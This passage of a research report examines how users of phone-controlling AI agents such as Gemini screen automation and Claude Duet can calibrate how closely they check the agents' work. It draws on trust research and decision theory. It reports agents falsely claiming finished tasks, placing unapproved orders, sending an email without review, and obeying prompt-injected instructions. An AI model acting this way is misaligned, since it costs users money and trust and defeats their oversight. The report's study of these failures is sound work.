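# Calibrating user reliance on phone-controlling AI agents that fail intermittently

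## What phone-controlling agents do and what their users are asked to watch

A phone-controlling agent is an AI system that carries out spoken or typed requests by operating the apps on a person's phone. It taps buttons, types into search boxes and fills shopping carts. Google added one to its Gemini assistant in early 2026 and by November had made it available in five countries, mainly for tasks like ordering food or calling a car.

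Phone-controlling agents usually do what people ask, but occasionally one buys the wrong item, messages the wrong person or reports that it has finished a job it hasn't. These intermittent failures occur in a small share of otherwise successful runs, with no pattern that the user can see. The makers acknowledge these errors and ask users to catch them, so users have to work out how much to leave to the agent and how much to check. Few researchers have studied this problem on phones, and most of the evidence comes from related settings such as web browsers, coding tools and aircraft.

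### From request to completion notice

The agent runs in a loop, which *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* describes for programmers. A program gives the AI model a screenshot and a goal, such as turning on dark mode. The model returns an action, which may be tapping, swiping, typing text or opening an app. The program carries out the action on the phone and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model has finished the task.

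Because the model works from the same screen images a person would see, it can operate apps whose developers haven't prepared for it. But each step depends on the model having read the preceding screen correctly. If the agent picks the wrong airport from a list of suggestions on the second screen, all the later screens can go smoothly and no error message will appear.

On Android phones, the loop runs inside a framework that Google's *Android Computer Control* describes for app developers. An assistant preinstalled by the phone maker asks the system for a session with up to six apps, and Android shows the owner a permission dialog. If the owner agrees, the system runs those apps on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant captures the screen and simulates taps, swipes and typing. The apps keep their existing data, so a ride app still holds the owner's account, saved addresses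 and past trips. The ride company can't distinguish the assistant's taps from the owner's.

One of Google's own example requests is "Book a ride to the airport." According to the feature's help page, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, as it stood in late June 2026, the user opens Gemini and makes the request by voice or text. If Gemini has a direct connection to a suitable service, it uses that instead of the screen. Otherwise, it may ask for more details and draw up an action plan, which the user can review and correct by typing a reply. It then opens the ride app on the virtual display. There it would typically select the destination field, enter the airport's name, pick one of the suggestions, and choose a car after a new screen shows the prices. Gemini keeps working in the background even if the user closes the chat. At the end, the chat shows instructions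 for the remaining step, which here is confirming the booking.

### What Google leaves to the user

In this report, oversight means everything the user does to notice and stop wrong actions, whether by watching, approving or reviewing afterwards. Google calls its phone-control feature screen automation and gives users several tools for overseeing it. A notification shows that a task is running. Tapping "View progress" opens a live view of the hidden display, "Take control" hands the app over to the user, and "Stop task" ends the run. McCullough (2026) announced the feature for Google in *The Intelligent OS* and promised that users could switch to manual control at any point and that Gemini would alert them before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

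Two of the safeguards work without the user watching. One is the confirmation, a prompt that holds an action until the user allows or denies it. Google's examples are messaging the driver and changing a delivery address. The other is the handover, in which the agent stops and the user carries out the step. Google reserves handovers for entering passwords and payment details, signing in, creating an account and finalizing a transaction. In the airport example, Gemini should therefore fill in the trip and leave the final tap to the passenger.

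Users also choose in advance between "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". This setting is coarse, since it governs whether Gemini may read and operate other apps' screens at all. A user cannot allow grocery lists automatically and still require a prompt for anything that involves a message or a booking.

Google words its safeguards cautiously. Gemini "may pause" for a handover and "aims to ask" for confirmation. The company also lists the errors a user should expect:

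- carrying out an instruction wrongly, or hitting the wrong thing on the screen
- buying or ordering something that the user never approved
- putting too many or too few of an item in the cart, or leaving one out
- reporting a job as finished when it is not
- handing the user a step that Gemini can usually manage alone

The second item seems to conflict with the promise to hand over at payment, but both can be true if the handover depends on the agent recognising that it has reached a checkout, as Google's wording suggests. The agent would have little warning in an app where a single "Reorder" button both fills the cart and places the order. Prompt injection could lead to the same result. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or an app's content, and the agent reads them as if they were part of its task. Google warns that such text could lead Gemini to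 place an order without confirmation or change a delivery address.

This is why the company relies on users to watch the agent. It tells them that "Monitoring your tasks is the most important way to protect against risk" and that its safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks". It also tells them "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. The AI company Anthropic gives similar advice for Claude in Chrome, an agent that works in a desktop browser. It advises users to "stay close and review what Claude does" when a task involves money, messages or important files, or to go back to approving each step.

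Background agents are appealing because their owners can do something else while the agent works. But a user who followed Google's guidance to the letter would keep the live view open for the whole task, which would save some taps but hardly any attention. Google softens the demand by asking users to watch more closely during important tasks and wherever "a mistake could be a problem". This is sensible, but it assumes that users can tell beforehand which tasks those are. A coffee order may seem safe, for example, but the agent could send it to last month's address. Google also doesn't say how often the errors it lists occur, so users have no published number to help them decide how closely to watch.

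In June, Google offered the feature only in the US and Korea, in English, on the Pixel 10 line and the Galaxy S26 series. On 10 November, it extended the feature to the UK, India and Japan, and to newer phones such as the Pixel 11 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). The feature remained a beta for adults. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 apps on the list that Google's servers send to ordinary phones, up from six at the March launch, and 20 more in testing. Slack, Microsoft Teams and Outlook are among them. Not every listed app works yet (Outlook, for one, did not), but the list suggests that Google plans to go beyond food and rides to tasks such as messaging colleagues, where a misdirected message is harder to take back than a mistaken food order.

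The division of labour had not visibly changed. Siddiqui asked Gemini to order food through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. The agent got out of an irrelevant settings screen, located the restaurant, chose the dish and the right portion size, and filled the cart, which also ended up containing a free dessert. Then it stopped and asked him to pay.

### Agents that run on a remote machine

Other companies offer agents that take requests through a phone app but carry them out on a computer in a data centre, so they are not strictly phone-controlling agents. They are relevant here because people can use them for the same errands, but the user's role is different.

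In October, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, a phone-controlling agent, to a waitlist of paying US subscribers. *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent that "keeps working even when you step away" and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. In practice, Duet takes most steps without asking. *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (Grush, 2026) describes it as running mostly in the background, even with the phone switched off, and prompting the user only before sensitive actions such as sending messages or signing documents. The user can follow its progress through a list of tasks.

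The rules behind those prompts are more specific than Google's. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Duet must ask before it sends a potentially sensitive message, makes a payment or deletes information. Payments and new accounts need approval every time. Some actions, such as trading securities and moving money between bank accounts, are prohibited even if the user would approve them. The approval card shows the proposed action, where it will go (including the recipients of a message) and what it contains. A separate automated check compares each action with what the user appears to want. Both the check and the card sit outside the model that does the work, so a hidden instruction on a web page cannot make the agent approve its own request.

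That arrangement deals with one weakness of an agent that decides for itself when to stop. It also makes each approval matter more, since the user has not watched the steps that led to it. Anthropic warns that "too many requests teach people to tap through them" and says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

Meta's Muse, released to US adults in September, asks for the user's approval earlier in the process. According to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, it draws up a plan and carries it out once the user authorizes it, while a second agent called Sentinel checks that Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Muse can fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* that each person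 "stays in control", but that control depends heavily on how much of the later work the plan made clear. Someone who approves "find a cheaper phone contract" may not expect the agent to negotiate for them.

Google also has an agent of this type, called Tasks, which is separate from its screen automation, the agent that stops at checkout. Since 17 November, Tasks has been able to phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). In the US it can pay by card, using tokens from Visa and Mastercard in place of the card number (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*).

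OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet for the company's personal agents, called dots. The wallet keeps the real card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with Face ID or a fingerprint. This is strong protection against a thief with someone else's phone, but catching a wrong item depends on the user's review, because the scan only confirms who approved the purchase. Steele adds that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process over time.

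### Sorting the failures

User reports support much of Google's list. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) screened 1,850 Reddit posts, analyzed the 221 that described unwanted results from screen-operating agents, and interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. They found misread instructions, clicks on the wrong element, inaccurate results and poor recovery from errors, with consequences such as wrong items, wrong quantities and misdirected messages. The study concerns web browsing, and complaints cannot show how often agents fail, especially the better agents of late 2026. Phone agents should still make the same kinds of error, because they work through the same loop and several interviewees had used their agents for takeaway orders or WeChat messages. Errors may be harder to notice on a phone,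 because a browser agent often works in a visible window, while Gemini's virtual display stays hidden until someone opens it.

For the person holding the phone, three distinctions matter more than the technical cause.

**Wrong step or overreach.** A wrong step is a failed attempt at what the user asked for, such as booking a ride to the wrong airport. Overreach is an action beyond the request, such as placing an order when the user only asked for milk and eggs to be added to the cart. The free dessert in Siddiqui's cart was harmless and may well have been the restaurant's own promotion, but a paid dessert that nobody requested would be overreach. Users can check for wrong steps by comparing the result with the request item by item, but overreach may appear where they have no reason to look, such as in a note to the driver or a changed default address.

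An agent's failure can be visible or silent. If the agent gets stuck on a login page and reports it, the failure is visible and the user loses a minute. In a silent failure, the task looks complete. For example, Gemini might report that a ride is booked for 6 a.m. when the app has it booked for 6 p.m., and the passenger finds out when no car arrives in the morning. Whether the user catches such an error depends largely on when they look. The wrong time may appear on the virtual display for a few seconds, where anyone with the live view open could see it, before a completion notice replaces it.

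**Reversibility.** A user can remove groceries that the agent wrongly put in a cart at any time before paying, but cannot take back a message once the wrong contact has read it. Many mistakes can be undone only for a while. A passenger can cancel a ride to the wrong airport, but if they notice too late, they will still miss the flight.

Purchases fall somewhere between. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa will treat disputes over agents' purchases much like any others, by asking whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. If an agent selects a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day and its owner approves the purchase with a fingerprint, the owner would probably struggle to get the money back, because the merchant has done nothing wrong and the fingerprint looks a lot like intent.

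The safeguards cover these cases unevenly. When the agent hands over control at payment, the user sees the total just before paying and is well placed to catch a doubled quantity. The handover is much less useful for catching an earlier mistake that the checkout page does not display. Confirmation requests can stop a stray message or a changed address, provided that the agent or a separate check recognises that the action needs confirmation. If the agent silently does more than the user asked and triggers neither safeguard, the user can catch it only by watching or by reviewing the agent's actions later, when it may be too late to undo them.

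Google's design therefore depends on the user watching a hidden process that nearly always goes right, and recognising the occasional wrong action while stopping it still helps. Can an ordinary user do this?

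## Reliance, trust and what it means for reliance to be calibrated

How closely users should watch an agent depends on what it is doing. Opening the live view for every coffee order wastes attention, but a user who never opens it will probably pay for a wrong ticket eventually. Researchers were studying this problem decades before phones could place orders, mostly with pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. They start by distinguishing trust, which is what people think of a machine, from reliance, which is what they do with it.

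### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a phone user means letting the agent act instead of checking its work or doing the job by hand.

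In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation also affect reliance, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine" it. A traveller with two suitcases and a train to catch may let Gemini book a ride unwatched despite not trusting it much. Someone who does trust it may still order pizza by hand, because three taps are quicker than explaining what they want.

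Trust and reliance also don't always match in experiments. Lee and See cite work in which people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. In another experiment, the people who scored highest on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. A researcher who had only the questionnaire scores would have guessed wrong about who caught more failures. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

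Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) distinguishes misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. In an example from Lee and See, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Disuse is failing to use automation that would help, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms. On a phone, users over-rely on an agent when they don't check actions they should check, and under-rely on it when they check or refuse actions it could safely do alone.

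Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse of automation, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can without enough regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator's role becomes a by-product. A phone agent that does the tapping and leaves its owner to monitor a hidden screen fits this description closely.

Lee and See use three notions to describe how well trust fits a system:

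- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust beyond the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a new model cuts an agent's error rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 and the user's trust barely moves, resolution is poor.
- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user with high functional specificity trusts the agent differently for groceries and for flights. With high temporal specificity, the user becomes more careful on the morning after a ride app has redesigned its screens.

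An expectation that is calibrated on average can still mislead a user about individual tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99% of grocery carts and 91% of flight bookings right. An owner who asks for both equally often and expects 95% accuracy is right on average, but underestimates the agent on groceries and overestimates it on flights. Google's permission setting is too coarse to let users set different rules for the two.

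Even a user whose trust is perfectly calibrated in this sense still has to decide what to check. An agent may be equally likely to order the wrong sandwich and book the wrong plane ticket, but the ticket deserves more checking because a mistake there usually costs more.

### When checking an action pays

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if the wrong action goes through. A user who doesn't check can expect to lose p × L on average. Checking has a cost, c, in time and attention, and catches a wrong action with probability d. A user who checks therefore pays c every time and still loses L when an error gets past them, for an expected total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper course when that total is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to:

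p × d × L > c

Google publishes no error rate, so the numbers here are only illustrative, and users have to estimate p from experience, which is hard when failures are rare. Suppose the agent gets 1 action in 500 wrong and a check catches 60% of errors. The check takes about ten seconds, which costs $0.05 for someone who values an hour at $18. For a $5 food order, the check is worth 1/500 × 0.6 × $5 = $0.006, about an eighth of its cost, so the user should let the agent proceed unchecked. For a $400 non-refundable ticket, it is worth $0.48, nearly ten times its cost, so the user should check. Under these assumptions, checking is worthwhile when an error would lose the user more than about $42.

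The same agent, with the same error rate, therefore warrants two levels of reliance. Reliance is calibrated when, for each action, the user relies on the agent as much as the stakes and the agent's record warrant.

Neither answer requires an exact value of p. Checking food orders is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than 1 in 60 wrong, while checking tickets is worthwhile unless it gets fewer than 1 in 4,800 wrong. A rough estimate is enough for most errands at either end of the scale, and only the purchases in the middle need a good one.

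The value of d is more doubtful because it depends on the type of error. A user who glances at the checkout page may nearly always notice a doubled quantity but hardly ever notice a wrong delivery address, if the page doesn't show the address. When d is zero, the check has no value, however high the stakes.

An undo button reduces L only if the user notices the error in time. Suppose the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours. If a passenger would notice a wrong date within a day 19 times out of 20, the expected loss from a wrong ticket is about $20 plus the bother of cancelling, so the passenger can skip the check. If the passenger would notice only half the time, the expected loss is still about $200 and the check is well worth making. Undo buttons therefore help least with silent failures, because nothing prompts the user to look again.

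A spending cap limits L directly. With a cap of $30 per order, checking a purchase is worth at most $0.036, which is less than the check costs. But ten wrong orders can each stay under the cap, and the cap doesn't limit the damage from a missed flight or a message sent to the wrong person. Users have to estimate L themselves for those errors. They should also set L above the purchase price if losing $400 would mean missing the rent.

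The inequality leaves out the harm that checking can do. If one check in a hundred leads the user to cancel a correct order, and sorting it out costs $1 of their time, each check costs about a cent more on average. That extra cent is more than checking a food order was worth, but it doesn't change whether the ticket is worth checking.

It also leaves out the option of not using the agent. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out when an AI agent should verify stored information before acting on it. In their example, an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago should send routine printed documents there without checking, but confirm the address before sending something valuable. They prove that as an error becomes more harmful, the best choice can shift from proceeding, to verifying, to declining without verifying. Declining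 can become the best choice because an imperfect check leaves some risk even when it finds nothing wrong.

The same holds for a person checking a phone agent. If a check catches 60% of errors and finds none, the chance of an error is still about 1 in 1,250. On a $50,000 bank transfer, that is an expected loss of $40. Most people would rather spend two minutes entering the transfer themselves. This is a good argument for handovers, and for Claude Duet's outright ban on moving money between bank accounts.

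In Wang and colleagues' simulated tests, a gate that adapted its checks to the action spent 33.9% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information. However, those checks were automatic and had known reliability. A person's reliability as a checker, d, is harder to estimate and may be lower at the end of a long day.

In long tasks, users also have to decide when to check the agent's work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules checks based on the time it takes to confirm that all is well, find the first wrong step, correct it and wait for the agent to redo the rest. They tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents filling shopping carts, editing images and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checks along the way cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

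The model assumes that users can find and fix every error, so mistakes only waste time. That is reasonable for a grocery cart before payment, and the results should carry over to that part of a phone task, but it isn't true of a sent message. For messages, the check that matters is the one just before sending, even if that isn't the most efficient place to pause.

People do seem to weigh costs and benefits roughly this way. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money and when the answers were easier to check. But they knew what a right answer was worth, and a phone user may not know what is at stake. Someone who thinks the agent is placing a $5 coffee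 order has little reason to look closely, even if the agent has just changed the default delivery address for every later order.

### One agent, five tasks

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reports how much 20 students trusted OpenClaw with different jobs. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a computer and can read and write files, send messages and execute commands. The students all used it for five tasks in the same order and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5.

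| Task | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the final version of an assignment and check for missing materials | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In Lee and See's terms, the students' trust was functionally specific. Their wish for approval was significantly higher for the email than for any other task. The assignment was supposed to have the highest stakes, but students were about as relaxed about it as about the schedule. Based on the inequality, this may be because OpenClaw only named a file for the assignment, which the student could check before handing anything in, whereas the email went to the professor before the student could read it.

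The students were bothered that OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them. All 20 mentioned this, including some who thought the email was fine. One wrote that the agent "did a good job with the information provided" but that sending without a second look was risky. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorization.

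Delegation regret can follow an action that the user asked for, which distinguishes it from overreach. One student admitted having told OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Many people apparently expect to see the email first, even when they say "write to my professor and send it". In the schedule task, OpenClaw did overreach slightly, by saving a file that nobody had asked for. Eight students mentioned their surprise, although the schedule was useful.

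It is less clear that the email's irreversibility caused the drop in trust. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so students may have trusted the agent less partly because it wrote a weaker email. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email and assignment tasks differed in several ways and that the fixed task order may have had an effect. The participants were all computer science undergraduates at one university, working with invented documents and a test email account. They also reacted strongly to the email partly because this version of OpenClaw sends without a preview. Gemini and Duet are supposed to ask before sending sensitive messages, so their users should be surprised in this way less often.

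The ratings also reflect only what students said they wanted, and wanting to be asked for approval is different from being ready to check the result. Students' wish to be asked rose sharply for the email, but their stated need to verify the result did not differ significantly between tasks. The study also did not compare their trust with how often OpenClaw failed at each task. It is good evidence that people don't hold a single level of trust in an agent, but it can't show whether their trust matched the agent's reliability.

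### Checking without distrust

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) argues that people routinely check what a chatbot tells them whether or not they trust it, which suggests that checking would not fade as people learned to trust a good agent. In a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly young and technically trained, 67.3% said that they double-checked information before acting on it. Their checking had no detectable relation to their trust (r = 0.01, where −1 would mean that the most trusting people always checked least). The same share wanted to approve a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically.

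This is a problem for anyone who uses checking to measure distrust, but not for calibrated reliance as defined here. A passenger can be confident that the agent is right 499 times in 500 and still check the $400 ticket, because checking is worthwhile under the inequality. Calibration depends on whether the routine is selective. Pyae's respondents seem to have had some sense of this, since 68% said they always verified facts but only 36.6% said they always verified creative ideas. Habitually checking every sandwich order would still be under-reliance, even if the user had little distrust of the agent.

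The survey also does not rule out a weak link between trust and checking. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, which was still not statistically significant. The survey measured each attitude with a single question, and people may overstate how often they check. Chatbot users can also check an answer before acting on it, whereas a phone agent may act before its owner has a chance to check.

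### Measuring calibrated reliance

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) makes a more basic objection about measurement: researchers often use the number of times people agree with an AI system to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. The paper also argues that calibration makes sense only where there is a right answer. For example, a hiker who follows correct advice about the shortest path and slips in the rain may have had perfectly calibrated trust but asked the wrong question.

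How often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure takes account of whether the AI was right. Questionnaires have a similar weakness, because the right level of trust depends on what is at stake. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) sensibly suggests that designers should aim for moderate-to-high trust and treat "I trust it completely" as a warning sign. But complete trust could be reasonable for a $5 order, and a much more cautious answer could still be too trusting for a bank transfer.

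Some newer measures take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance measures whether people who were wrong at first switched when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance measures whether people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Both require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Phone users don't do this. They don't, for example, fill a shopping cart themselves so that they can compare it with the agent's.

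*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the loss from relying on an AI too much or too little overall and the loss from relying on it in the wrong places. Suppose exactly 2 in every 1,000 of an agent's actions are wrong, and a user stops 2 in every 1,000. The user's overall level of reliance is right, but if they pick those 2 at random, they will almost certainly stop two correct actions and let the errors through. The framework also measures losses in payoffs, so booking the wrong ticket counts as a larger loss than ordering the wrong sandwich.

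Benk and Sokol reply that this works only when the decision problem is already settled, with known goals and outcomes. Many phone errands are settled enough. If a passenger asked for a car at 6 a.m., a booking for 6 p.m. is wrong. A request like "Find me a good hotel" is less settled. In the preliminary study for Zhou and colleagues' model, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that was slightly more expensive but had better transport, and participants couldn't easily say whether this was a mistake. A researcher could score the agent on the dates and the city, but would have to ask the user about the rest.

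Where there is a right answer, a good measure of reliance has to count both the wrong actions the user stopped and the right actions the user let through. Suppose two users each review the same 1,000 actions, 10 of which are wrong. One approves everything without looking. The other checks every action, stops 6 of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 20 right ones.

| | Approves everything | Checks everything |
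|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right actions let through | 990 of 990 | 970 of 990 |
| Agreement with the agent | 100% | 97.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 99% | 97.6% |

The user who never looked scores higher on overall accuracy, a measure that 16 of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported. But the first two rows show that this user is rubber-stamping, or approving right and wrong actions at the same rate, which overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

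Which user did better depends on how much money each error would lose. Suppose each check costs $0.05 and each mistaken stop costs $1, so that the careful user spends $70 in all. If the actions are $5 food orders, catching 6 errors saves $30, and the careful user ends up $40 worse off than the careless one. If they are $400 tickets, catching 6 errors saves $2,400, and the careful user ends up $2,330 better off. A stop should count as catching an error only if it comes in time to prevent it.

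Both rates are hard to measure in ordinary use. If the agent gets 1 in 500 such actions wrong, someone who had it carry out 20 a week would get about two wrong ones a year, so researchers who want to know how well people catch errors usually have to plant them.

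## What users can learn from experience about rare, severe failures

After a year, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a week will have a record of about a thousand runs. That record is good evidence about frequent errors but poor evidence about errors that occur once in several hundred runs, and people tend to conclude more from it than it supports.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails at random on 1 task in 500. The probability of 100 successes in a row is (499/500)^100, so about 82% of users see no failure in their first 100 tasks. After 500 tasks, or about six months, 37% still haven't seen one. Up to that point, those users have had the same experience as someone with a perfect agent.

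A clean record can rule out an agent that fails often. If an agent failed on 3% of tasks, only about 1 user in 20 would complete 100 tasks without seeing a failure. So by the usual 95% standard, 100 clean tasks rule out failure rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tasks, so bringing it below 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 clean tasks.

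| True failure rate | Users who see no failure in 100 tasks | Users who see no failure in 500 tasks | Clean runs needed to rule this rate out | Time needed at 20 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | under 0.01% | 150 | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% | 1,500 | 17 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 30,000 | 29 years |

Whether this matters depends on what the user is deciding. In the earlier example, checking a $5 food order is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than 1 in 60 orders wrong. About 180 correct orders in a row would rule that out, so someone who orders lunch every day could eventually have good reason to stop checking. Checking a $400 ticket is worthwhile unless the agent gets fewer than 1 in 4,800 wrong, and establishing that would take more than 14,000 correct bookings in a row, which is more than anyone will make.

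Real records are even weaker evidence, because users count only the failures they notice. If users never notice half of an agent's errors, 100 runs that look clean rule out only failure rates above about 6%. The record may also contain few runs of the task in question. If it consists of 96 food orders and 4 flight bookings, and booking flights is harder for the agent, then only the 4 bookings are good evidence about the next flight, and an agent that fails on half its bookings could still complete 4 without a failure.

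Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, gives a best estimate instead of a bound. A user who initially considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely should, after n runs with k failures, put the chance that the next run fails at (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 clean runs, that is 1/102, or just under 1%. If the next run fails, the estimate rises to 2/103, or about 2%.

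One failure therefore doubles the estimate, and both figures are well above the true rate of 0.2%. A second user might initially believe that the agent fails about 1 time in 500, as firmly as if they had already seen some 500 runs. The same 100 clean runs lower this user's estimate to 1 in 600, and the failure raises it to about 1 in 300. When failures are this rare, a user's initial belief affects the estimate more than the first 100 tasks do. Both users saw the same results, but their estimates differ by a factor of nearly six, both after the clean runs and after the failure.

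### Frequency teaches nothing about severity

These calculations treat all failures alike. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the agent's errors is severe, such as a private message sent to the wrong person, so that a severe failure happens once in 10,000 tasks. A user who gives the agent a thousand tasks a year has a 90% chance of having no severe failure that year. The user will probably see an error or two, but each has a 95% chance of being mild.

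If about one error in 20 is severe, and a mild error costs $5 and a severe one $2,000, severe errors account for about 95% of the expected loss. A user whose agent has ordered the wrong sandwich three times has learned a little about how often the agent fails and what a wrong sandwich costs, but nothing about what a misdirected message would cost and almost nothing about how likely one is.

Some severe failures may not have a stable rate. Prompt injection, for example, happens only when an attacker attempts it, so a hundred runs without an attempt give users no evidence of how the agent would handle one.

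### How people judge risks they learn by trial

Psychologists call a choice a "decision from description" if it is based on stated odds, and a "decision from experience" if it is based on the person's own trials. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two in an experiment with 100 students in Haifa. Half the students read the odds of two gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, and then made one choice for real money.

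One of the six problems closely resembles the choice a phone user faces. The students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The certain loss is like checking the agent's work, on which a user always spends a little effort. The gamble was slightly worse on average, but 72% of the students who had learned by pressing buttons took it, compared with 36% of those who had read the odds.

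The other problems showed the same pattern. Students who learned from experience chose as if the rare event were less likely than it was, while students who read a description chose as if it were more likely. On average, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points.

Much of the difference came from how little the students explored. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times in all, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent results, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

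Later experiments support the finding, though the average effect is smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the definition. It was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and much smaller when both options were risky. Choosing between letting an agent's purchase go through unchecked and checking it carefully is closer to the choice between a risky option and a safe one, provided that the check catches most errors.

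Researchers disagree about why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that Fox and Hadar attributed the whole effect to sampling error in 2006, because people who draw small samples often don't encounter the rare event and so can hardly give it its proper weight. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is only part of the cause. The meta-analysis partly supports both views. Small samples were the largest cause, and in 36% of trials people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes, but a gap remained when sampling error had practically disappeared.

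Sampling error alone is enough to mislead phone users. The rarest event in the Haifa experiment had a probability of 2.5%. The median person in the meta-analysis drew 20 times, and if an agent fails 1 time in 500, 96% of people who use it 20 times would see no failure. Wulff and colleagues also found that, in choices between a risky and a safe option, the gap grew as the outcome became rarer. But these were games for small sums, and people may be more careful when a $400 ticket is at stake than when they could lose 64 cents.

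*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were also the most extreme. Rarity still had a considerably larger effect than extremity. Extremity also reduces this underweighting only for people who have experienced the extreme outcome, and most phone users will not have.

### Warnings against a clean record

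Most users have never seen their agent fail severely, but they may have read a warning, such as Google's, that it could buy something they never approved. Whether their experience or the warning influences them more seems to depend partly on which came first.

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, had students choose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Some students were warned about the loss before they began, and others after 50 choices, when they were also told that the risk had been there from the start. From then on, both groups had the same information, and Bayes' rule implies that the order in which they received it should make no difference.

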